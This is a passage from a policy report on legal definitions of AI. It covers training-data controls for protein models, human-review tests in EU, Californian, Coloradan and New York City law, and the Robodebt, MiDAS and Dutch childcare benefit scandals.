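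Controls on training data may be more precise. Before releasing the open version of ESM3, its developers removed 10.6 million sequences from its training data, including those of viruses and of organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. They then compared it with a model of the same size trained on all the data, measuring how well each model's predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory results, where 1 would be a perfect match. With the sequences removed, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on others.

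The developers reduced the model's ability in the sensitive area with almost no loss elsewhere. The loss within that area matters, because vaccine researchers study viral mutations too. The developers made this change voluntarily, and it would take a law to make others do the same. Such a law could refer to categories of data, which are easier to check than a model's generality.

Legislators could also regulate the supply of DNA. Laboratories commonly order DNA from specialist companies, which can check both the sequence and the customer. These checks work whether the customer used ESM3, a chatbot or a textbook, so legislators could require them without defining AI. But the checks depend on every supplier taking part. Companies also tend to compare orders with known hazards, while design tools are made to produce new sequences, so the checks have to improve along with the tools.

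The argument that these tools need expert users has weakened most quickly. General-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised software for a user, who may no longer need to know how to prompt a protein model or interpret its results. Ruiz Serra and colleagues list agentic research platforms as an emerging trend in the field. An agent can't supply a laboratory, but it can supply some of the knowledge that Peppin and others count as a barrier. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* argues that the effect of language models may not be transformative but could still gradually lower the barriers of expertise.

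Agents also give European regulators some indirect influence over the tools. The model behind a leading agent generates text and probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so its provider must assess and reduce biological risks. The Commission advises providers who dispute their classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use, which suggests that it considers access to outside software when judging what a model can do. An assessment of an agent could therefore include what happens when it has access to ESM3.

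That would cover the inexperienced user who relies on the agent, but not the trained biologist who downloads the open model and uses it directly. It may also miss the company that connects the agent to the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute, and linking an agent to a protein model takes almost none.

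## Does a law still apply when a person makes or shares the decision?

The caseworker who follows a computer's risk score is the hardest of the five test systems to fit to a definition of AI, because those definitions describe software and she is a person. In the EU, the outcome of her case seldom depends on the definition. If a computer learned from past files how to score families, the scoring software is an AI system, even though she makes the decision. Most laws then apply a separate test of how much of the decision the person really makes. These tests differ more than the definitions do, and California and Colorado have rewritten theirs since 2025.

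### Four ways of combining people and machines

| Combination | Example | Does the EU definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides with a computer's advice | A caseworker reads a risk score, then chooses which families to investigate | Yes, if the software learned from data |
| A person signs off the computer's output | A bank clerk approves every refusal that a credit model proposes | Yes, if the software learned from data |
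| Hidden workers do the work of a supposed AI product | People in a call centre place orders that a company says its AI places | No, if the software only passes requests to them |
| Living tissue does the computing | Brain cells on a chip learn to play a simple video game | Probably |

A person who takes a program's advice or approves what it proposes doesn't change how the program works, so the program's status as AI doesn't change either. The EU Act also doesn't adopt the OECD's 2019 idea that staff can be part of the system.

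A product that depends on hidden workers may not be AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The app was supposed to buy goods from any online shop with one tap. According to the indictment, Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed these purchases. Prosecutors allege that the actual automation rate was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors, many of them at a call centre in the Philippines, entered the orders by hand.

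On those facts the app was ordinary software that forwarded requests. The EU Act would do almost nothing for its customers, who might have wanted to know that strangers saw their purchases. The Act's transparency rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, not when a person is doing the work. The prosecutors didn't need a definition of AI, because they alleged that Saniger misrepresented what his company did. A product that uses a model for easy orders and sends the rest to workers does contain an AI system, but a customer can't tell it from one that relies entirely on workers.

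Computing on living tissue raises a different doubt, about whether something that learns is a machine. In an experiment published in *Neuron* in 2022, Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 brain cells on a chip with electrodes and connected it to a version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses encoded the position of the ball, and the cells' firing moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and a random one after a miss. Within five minutes of play, the rallies were getting longer.

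This device would count as machine-based, since the Commission accepts biological systems that compute. It also seems to infer, because nobody wrote rules for moving the paddle and the cells' responses changed through feedback, like the robot arm that learns by trial and error. Taken literally, the Commission's phrase would also cover the caseworker's brain, which nobody intends, so the sensible limit is that someone must have engineered the device. Laws that rely on training compute would be harder to apply, since neurons don't perform arithmetic operations that a developer could add up. The EU Act imposes no duties for the Pong player, because playing games is not a high-risk use.

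### "Solely" and the SCHUFA judgment

The oldest human-involvement test comes from data protection law and applies whether or not the software is AI. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a statute allows them or the person explicitly consents, but they normally have to let the person contest the result before a human. The word "solely" was already in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, and a French law of 1978 contained the same idea.

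A company could avoid a law that covers only fully automated decisions by putting an employee at the end of the process and saying that she decides. European data protection authorities closed part of this loophole with guidelines that require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token gesture does not count.

The Court of Justice closed more of this gap on 7 December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). Schufa is a German credit bureau that sells banks a score estimating how likely someone is to repay. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked Schufa for information about the score. Schufa described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied information that banks used to make their own decisions.

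That argument would have left the applicant with nobody to ask, because Schufa hadn't made the decision and the bank didn't know how Schufa calculated the score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The duties therefore applied to Schufa, although it did not itself refuse loans.

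The judgment does not define how much reliance counts as strong, and counting how often people agree with a score won't settle the question. If the caseworker opens an investigation for 98 of every 100 high scores, she may be deferring to the computer, or the scores may be good and she may have reached the same view herself. A regulator could check whether she is deferring by putting wrong scores into a few test files and seeing whether she notices.

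### Adding a person under the AI Act

A human reviewer matters much less under the EU AI Act, because its main duties depend on what the provider built the system for. Under the 2021 proposal, every AI system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. The Council's 2022 version exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and Parliament's 2023 version covered only those that posed a significant risk of harm. Article 6(3) of the final Act combines the two ideas. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it is meant only to:

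- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May, interpret these exemptions narrowly. Human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so a provider can't escape the high-risk category "simply by adding" a requirement for it. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the software's task is procedural or preparatory. High-risk systems already require human oversight, and the Commission has good reason not to let providers escape that duty by complying with it.

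The draft's examples show how little the software may contribute and still be exempt. A program that files visa documents under "identity documents" or "travel itinerary" can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it labels them "useful" or "less useful" for the official. A program that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome in the individual case is not, even if the officer is free to ignore the recommendation.

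None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, where it means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as reliability or likely behaviour, from personal data. The caseworker's software does this, so if it helps to decide who keeps a listed benefit, it is high-risk however carefully she reads the files. The rule can also protect the people who make the decisions. The Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring decisions. The tool could be exempt if it didn't also profile the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

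A provider might try to divide a high-risk system into harmless parts, such as one program that extracts the text of job applications, another that tags the skills mentioned, and a third that counts how many match the vacancy. Under the draft, the European Commission would treat them as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about applicants. The Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work through linked actions. Functions that are genuinely separable and don't feed into the assessment of a case can still be exempt.

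A recruiter might also paste applications into an ordinary chatbot and ask it to rank them. If the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising contradicts it. This could make many general chatbots high-risk unless their providers state clearer limits in all their materials, so providers have reason to oppose this position before the Commission finalizes it.

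The main weakness of Article 6(3) is that providers assess their own systems, although they must document their reasoning and an authority can later ask to see it. The test applies only to AI systems, so it doesn't cover fully automated decisions based on hand-written rules.

### How California narrowed its rule

In California, by contrast, human involvement can take a tool outside the rules altogether. The state's privacy statute requires the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decision-making but doesn't define the term. The agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* covered any computing tool that used personal information to carry out a decision, replace a human decision-maker or "substantially facilitate" a person's decision. A score substantially facilitated a decision if it was a key factor in it. A bank clerk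 who relied mainly on a credit score would have been using covered technology even if she made the final choice.

The California Privacy Protection Agency formally proposed this wording in November 2024, and business groups objected. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the proposal exceeded the agency's authority and encroached on work that belonged to the legislature and the governor. One of the comments the agency published objected that the rule would regulate human decisions under a power to regulate automated ones. That objection has some force, since a clerk who studies a score and thinks about it has not automated anything in the ordinary sense, but it has much less force when the clerk always does what the score suggests.

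Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025) reports that lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom also pressed the agency to scale back its rules, while nearly 30 unions, digital rights groups and privacy groups urged it to go ahead with them. The board told its staff on 4 April 2025 to narrow the rules, and Newsom then wrote that he was "pleased", according to the National Law Review. On 1 May the board voted unanimously for the narrower text. Two leaders whom observers saw as pro-consumer, including the board member who led the drafting, had left the agency in the preceding months.

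The final definition, which Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes, covers technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. That means using its output to make a decision "without human involvement". A person counts as involved only if she:

- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses it, along with any other relevant information;
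- has the authority to make or change the decision.

These conditions require more than a signature. A clerk who could overrule a credit score but never opens the file fails the second condition, so her bank is using covered technology. But the bank itself judges whether its clerks meet the conditions. Critics told Jefferson Public Radio that companies could opt out of the rules by claiming that their tools were only advisory, and law firms have in effect confirmed this. According to the National Law Review, organisations can avoid "burdensome compliance activities" with enough human involvement.

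The agency set the same three conditions for reviewers who hear appeals. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Meeting* (2025), a transcript of its 1 May meeting, a business whose tool decides alone need not let people opt out if they can appeal to a reviewer who meets those conditions. A company can therefore use such a reviewer before the decision, to stay outside the rules, or afterwards, to avoid having to offer an opt-out.

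The narrower text also dropped the definition of AI, which had been almost identical to the OECD's 2023 wording. The California Privacy Protection Agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that the definition was no longer necessary. One commenter feared that companies would now claim that their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency correctly rejected this concern, since its rules apply to any technology that replaces human decisions, whatever anyone calls it.

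Staff estimated that the changes would cut the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules by 83%, from $834 million to $143 million. Jennifer Urban, who chaired the board, called the result "cut to the bone". Staff also told the board that, by a preliminary estimate, at most about 10% of the firms subject to the privacy statute would have to comply. News reports said that 90% of the businesses originally covered would drop out. The staff's earlier analysis had used three scenarios, in which the draft covered 25%, 50% or 100% of the firms subject to the statute. A fall to 10% would remove 90% of the covered firms only if the draft had covered all of them. If it had covered 25%, the fall would remove 60%.

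The human-involvement wording was not the only cause of the fall. The board also limited the rules to "significant" decisions about people and dropped separate provisions on extensive profiling and on using personal data to train such tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) still complained in late May that the proposal was too broad. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

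### How Colorado rewrote its law

Colorado's 2024 Act covered an AI system if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. The law that replaced it, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minimal factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

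Suppose a landlord's software gives an applicant a poor rating, but the letting agent rejects him because he never sent proof of income. The 2024 Act arguably covered the software, because the rating was capable of altering the outcome. Under the new law, the landlord can argue that the rating had no effect. It is unclear how much this difference matters in practice, because the new law lists scoring as a way to affect an outcome, and the list ends with anything else that meaningfully alters "how" a decision is made. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) concludes that the new law still applies broadly. Colorado cut the law's duties more than its coverage. It dropped the requirements to run risk programmes, assess impacts and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and kept mainly notices, explanations and some rights for people who receive an unfavourable decision.

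Governor Jared Polis had been asking for revisions since the 2024 Act passed. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new text to the recommendations of a bipartisan legislative committee. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader who sponsored the new text, told CBS News that the original was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

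Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 Act on 27 April 2026, less than three weeks before Polis signed its replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could also delay the new law, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

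Colorado uses human review differently from California. The law still applies when someone checks each output in advance, as long as the output affects the result. A person who receives an unfavourable decision can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". This protects applicants better than California's test does, because the review takes place in a dispute, where someone has a reason to check how well it was done. But the company has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute doesn't define.

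Several exclusions also depend on what the person does. The law does not cover a tool that someone uses only to summarise, translate or organise information for human review, or a spreadsheet that needs human analysis and contains no machine learning. It also excludes technology used for fraud prevention, so a risk score like the caseworker's could fall outside the law if its purpose is to find false claims.

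Colorado's law is more lenient toward general chatbots than the European Commission's draft. It excludes a chatbot that answers consumers' questions if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. A recruiter who pastes applications into a chatbot might still bring it within the law, because the exclusion depends on what any "person" intends and she intends to use it for hiring.

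### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion tools independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The city council's original 2020 bill covered statistical systems that automatically filter candidates. The version that became law in 2021 covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score, and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

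The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to explain those words. During its consultation in 2022, one commenter asked for more examples of tools that fall outside the definition, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) records. Under the final rules, a tool is covered only if the employer:

- relies on its output alone;
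- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- or uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The table shows how all five tests apply to two recruiters who receive the same machine-learned score for each applicant. One always follows the score. The other reads every application carefully and uses the score as a minor factor, though it occasionally decides the outcome.

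| Test | Always follows the score | Uses it as a minor factor |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered, because the human role is a formality | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | High-risk | High-risk, because the tool profiles applicants |
| California | Covered | Not covered, if she meets the three conditions |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Covered | Covered when the score affects the outcome |
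| New York City | Covered | Not covered |

New York's emphasis on weight is easy to apply, but also easy to get around. Suppose a company ranks applicants by adding 60% of an interview mark to 40% of a program's score, both out of 100. The interview has more weight, so the company can conclude that the program doesn't substantially assist the decision. But if interviewers give everyone between 70 and 80, the interviews can separate two applicants' totals by at most 6 points. If the program's scores run from 20 to 90, they can separate the totals by up to 28 points, so the program largely determines the ranking even though the law doesn't cover it.

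Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and few have concluded that it does. Shortly after the law took effect in July 2023, Fleischer-Black found published audits from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for candidates. By September 2024, around 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some employers had stopped using such tools.

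*Null Compliance* takes its title from the fact that an outsider can learn almost nothing from a missing audit. The employer may be breaking the law, may not use a scoring tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't substantially assist anyone. Because employers make that decision themselves, the published audits are also hard to interpret. An audit compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 0.9. A ratio below 0.8 is the usual warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair, or that employers with worse results found reasons not to publish.

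The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. His December 2025 report called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*. Some of those instances may involve the same company, and a sample of 32 is weak evidence about the city's employers in general. But the comparison shows that the city missed problems it could have found.

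According to the comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department that enforces Local Law 144 had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed no AI use and posted no audit. The department has promised to enforce the law more actively, but to tell whether a tool is covered, an inspector would need to know how the employer weighs its scores. The law doesn't require employers to record why they decided that a tool was not covered, whereas a provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act must write down its reasons.

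## Which laws reach automated systems that are not AI?

The EU's definition leaves out software that only carries out rules people wrote, but such software can still harm many people. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian programme called Robodebt used simple arithmetic to demand money from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis. Laws on public decisions, personal data and discrimination apply to programs like this whether or not they are AI, but in most cases only after the harm has happened.

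### How Robodebt worked

Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office held a different figure, the total that each employer had paid the person over a longer period. The Department of Human Services compared the two. National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation report, sets out the method:

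1. Take the person's income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the result with the earnings the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, invite the person to prove that it is wrong.
5. If the person can't, demand repayment.

Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings while she is on benefits. The system divides 26,000 dollars by the 26 fortnights in the year and treats her as earning 1,000 dollars in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

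The size of the false debt depends on the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100. If the system wrongly attributes earnings of 1,000 dollars a fortnight to her, it cuts the benefit by 450 dollars and calculates an overpayment of 5,850 dollars over 13 fortnights. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to 6,435 dollars even though she owes nothing.

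Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, was in almost this position. She worked full-time for the first half of the financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit.

The average is right only for people who earn the same amount all year, and few people on benefits do. According to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the later public inquiry, fewer than 3% of people with earnings on youth payments had a stable income across the year, as did around 5% of people on the main unemployment benefit.

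The system did have some rules for varied circumstances. It averaged income over whatever period the employer had given, so exact dates from her employer would have spared the woman in the example. But employers didn't have to be more precise than the financial year, according to the inquiry's overview (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023)). The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Its officers had checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details. The new scheme planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years, and left people to find payslips up to five years old, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

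By late January 2017, the online system had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed. Some had moved house and never saw the first letter.

### The legal outcome

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed.

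In November 2019 the government settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. It then refunded the money. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judge put the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more, of which the government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. He called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million from an earlier settlement. Services Australia does not expect to start paying people who want an individual assessment until mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

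In July 2023 a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had hidden the legal weakness from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Department of Social Services in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. It didn't refer the two officials for prosecution because key admissions from its investigation can't be used in a criminal court.

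### Fraud findings by default in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged wages and used the averages to accuse people of fraud. Its system, MiDAS, spread each claimant's quarterly income evenly over every week of the quarter, according to the court opinion in vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. A worker who earned 6,500 dollars in the first five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned 500 dollars in each of the 13 weeks.

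*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS handled discrepancies. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, due within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If the claimant did not answer, it recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take it from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who says she never saw her questionnaire, received a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

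MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a state review of some of them found 93% of the fraud findings wrong. The 93% probably describes the more than 20,000 cases the agency reviewed that year, all of which the computer had decided alone.

The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Findings based on averaged wages made up 72% of the reversals, or nearly 5,000 cases. Some of those claimants may still have committed fraud, since the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers didn't. Even so, staff involvement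 was a weak safeguard, because staff who decided fraud cases worked from the same decision rules as the computer.

The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. In January 2024 a state court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement for the victims, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). In the separate Cahoo case, a federal appeals court had ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law (Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023)).

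### The Dutch model that learned

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong. IAPP reports that the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Income was another indicator, and NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reported that low-income applicants received higher risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials saw the score but not the reasons for it.

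The tax authority investigated the parents the model selected and suspended their payments. A missing signature could be enough for officials to call a parent a fraudster and demand a large sum at once. They wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model was only part of the cause. Amnesty International also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and pressure on the authority to recover enough money to pay for fraud detection. A perfectly fair model would have selected a different mix of parents, but they would have gone through the same process.

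### The three systems under the EU definition

The Dutch model would count as an AI system, since it derived its method from past cases. It would also be high-risk if the authority used it today, because it profiled people to decide who kept a benefit.

Robodebt would not count as an AI system. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of "a system of business rules" that could not depart from defined actions. Officials decided how the system would divide income across fortnights, what it would compare the result with, and what would happen if a person did not respond.

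MiDAS would probably fall outside too. The federal court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The Michigan agency itself wrote what it called the system's logic trees, whereas an algorithm built the similar-sounding decision tree in the semi-automated credit scorecard from loan records.

Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* about a program that decides asylum claims by rules people wrote, however complex the rules or serious the consequences.

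### Laws that don't ask whether a system is AI

Before anyone uses high-risk AI in the EU, its providers will have to manage its risks, test its accuracy, document it and make human oversight possible. The table compares those duties with the requirements of other laws that can apply to hand-written rules.

| Law or measure | What it requires | What it lacks beside the high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
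| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | An impact assessment before use, notice, an explanation and a way to contest the decision | Reach beyond federal departments, and fines |
| Administrative law | Legal authority and evidence for each decision, and usually a fair procedure | Testing before use |
| Data protection law | Lawful, fair and accurate use of personal data | Detailed technical standards for the software |
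| Discrimination law | No unjustified disadvantage for protected groups | Any remedy for errors that affect everyone alike |
| Consumer law | Honest dealing by businesses | Reach over most benefits offices |
| Public registers | A published description of the system | Any duty to correct it |

Canada's directive comes closest to the European duties. Custis and colleagues quote its definition, which covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers" and names rules-based systems and regression among the techniques. The credit scorecard, the benefits rule and the caseworker's risk score would all qualify if a federal department used them, however the software acquired its method.

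The directive is an instruction from the government to its own departments. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that places it at one of four levels of impact. Higher levels bring more duties, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The directive would have covered Robodebt, because it replaced the officers who used to check files. It is less certain that the questionnaire would have stopped it, because officials fill it in themselves, and in Australia some officials misled the people responsible for checking the proposal.

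Administrative law did stop Robodebt, but only after the scheme had run for more than four years. Members of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals set aside some of the debts because averaging alone didn't prove the money was owed. The department obeyed each ruling in the individual case and carried on with the scheme, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions. When another recipient, Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging. A government can keep conceding cases this way until someone insists on a ruling.

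Data protection law has applied to automated systems largely regardless of the technique they use. On 25 November 2021 the Dutch regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the childcare benefits case (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021)) because the tax authority had used applicants' dual nationality (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). In 2022 the regulator imposed a larger fine, €3.7 million, over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)), a tool that needs no machine learning. In 2024 it found that the student finance agency had also broken the GDPR by assessing students' risk of abusing grants on criteria such as their type of education (DataGuidance's *Netherlands*).

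The Dutch Data Protection Authority also monitors algorithms without separating them from AI. Its *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands July 2023* (2023) treats a single fixed algorithm and a neural network together. The regulator's first fine came sixteen months after the tax authority had stopped using the childcare model in July 2020. Article 22 of the GDPR, on fully automated decisions, would also have applied to schemes like Robodebt and MiDAS had they operated in Europe.

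Discrimination law suits the Dutch case better than the other two because a citizenship indicator singles out a group that the law protects. Averaging singles out people with irregular work, and being a casual worker or a student is not normally a protected characteristic.

Consumer law covers similar systems run by private companies. The customer in the Bulgarian case might argue that the telephone company's software miscalculated his bill, and he could dispute the charge without showing that the software is AI. But a benefits office is not normally a trader, so consumer law wouldn't have helped anyone in the three schemes.

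Registers let people find out that a system exists. One entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register describes risk profiles for checking pensions and child benefits. It gives the legal basis, describes legal and ethical tests before use, and states that staff decide what happens to the benefit. The register also lists an algorithm that helps to compensate the parents in the childcare scandal. A register helps only if agencies fill it in. In Australia, the information regulator looked at the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

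The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Australian government consider a single legal framework for automation in public services, with a clear route to review, published business rules and a body to audit the systems. The government is still developing one. On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, described in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which would require staff to be able to override high-risk decisions. The policy paper behind it, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, defines automated decision-making as using automated technology to make decisions or help people make them, which includes systems that only follow hand-written rules.

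The dispute that prompted the bill concerns a tool that has set funding levels for older Australians' care since November 2025. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, and the health department received 834 requests for internal review.

### Should AI law cover hand-written rules?

Some scholars want to widen the AI Act itself. Hermanns and colleagues cite the legal scholar Krönke, who argues that it should cover complex rule-based systems because they can carry the risks people associate with AI, such as a lack of transparency. The counterargument is that people can read hand-written rules and that other law already applies to bad decisions.

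Robodebt partly supports the first part of the reply. Anyone who knew about the averaging could explain the flaw in a sentence, as lawyers did in 2014 and the main welfare charities' council did in a letter to the minister in December 2016. But the debt notices gave no explanation, so the arithmetic was as obscure to the people who received them as a neural network would have been.

Expert readers also missed the problem. The Ombudsman examined the business rules in 2017 and concluded that they accurately captured the legal requirements. His office had received the 2014 legal advice, but with a false explanation of why it no longer mattered. People can learn what a program does by reading its rules, but they also need honest information about the law to judge whether the program should do it.

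The other part of the reply is true of remedies but not of prevention. Existing law led to refunds and settlements in Australia and Michigan, but only after years of hardship. A duty to test accuracy before launch would probably have exposed the averaging with little work, because the department had years of manually checked files and could have compared the averaged figures with real payslips. The department ran a pilot in 2015 but expanded the scheme without properly evaluating the results.

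Other duties for high-risk systems would have helped less. Standards for training data serve no purpose when a system isn't trained. Human oversight helps only if staff may depart from the rules. In Michigan, a consulting firm had advised that examiners review the computer's proposed decisions and get a manager's approval whenever they disagreed. But the agency let the computer decide many cases alone.

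Widening the Act would add little burden for most ordinary software, because the main duties apply only to high-risk uses. But owners of systems such as benefits calculators, many of which are simple and accurate, would have to document and test them to the same standard as a learned model.

The cases make a good argument for testing and disclosure duties on hand-written rules in benefits and similar decisions. They give less support to applying all of AI law to those rules. If the AI Act's high-risk duties had applied at the time, they would have protected the Dutch parents only in relation to the model. The demand to repay everything over a missing signature came from rules and policies that officials could have applied without a computer.

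## Should the law define AI at all?

The EU definition leaves out programs like Robodebt but covers much software that does little harm, such as spam filters and phone keyboards that have learned to predict the next word. Whether that breadth is a fault depends on what a company has to do once its product meets the definition.

### Does a broad definition cost anything?

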